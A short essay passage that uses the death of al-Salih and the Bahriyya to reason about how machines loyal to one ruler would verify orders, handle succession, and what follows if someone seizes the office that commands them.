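Even a flawless system needs a rule about whose orders to obey. After al-Salih died, his widow and a few officials ran Egypt for months by issuing orders in his name. Machines loyal to one man would need a way to tell that he was alive and that an order really came from him, or his closest aides could rule through them in the same way. If the machines would obey nobody else, his death could leave the country with an army that no one could command. A ruler could avoid this by naming an heir for them to obey, but he would then have to trust the heir not to take over early. Unlike the Bahriyya, machines loyal to an office would serve whoever held it next, but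 anyone who seized the office would also gain control of the army.
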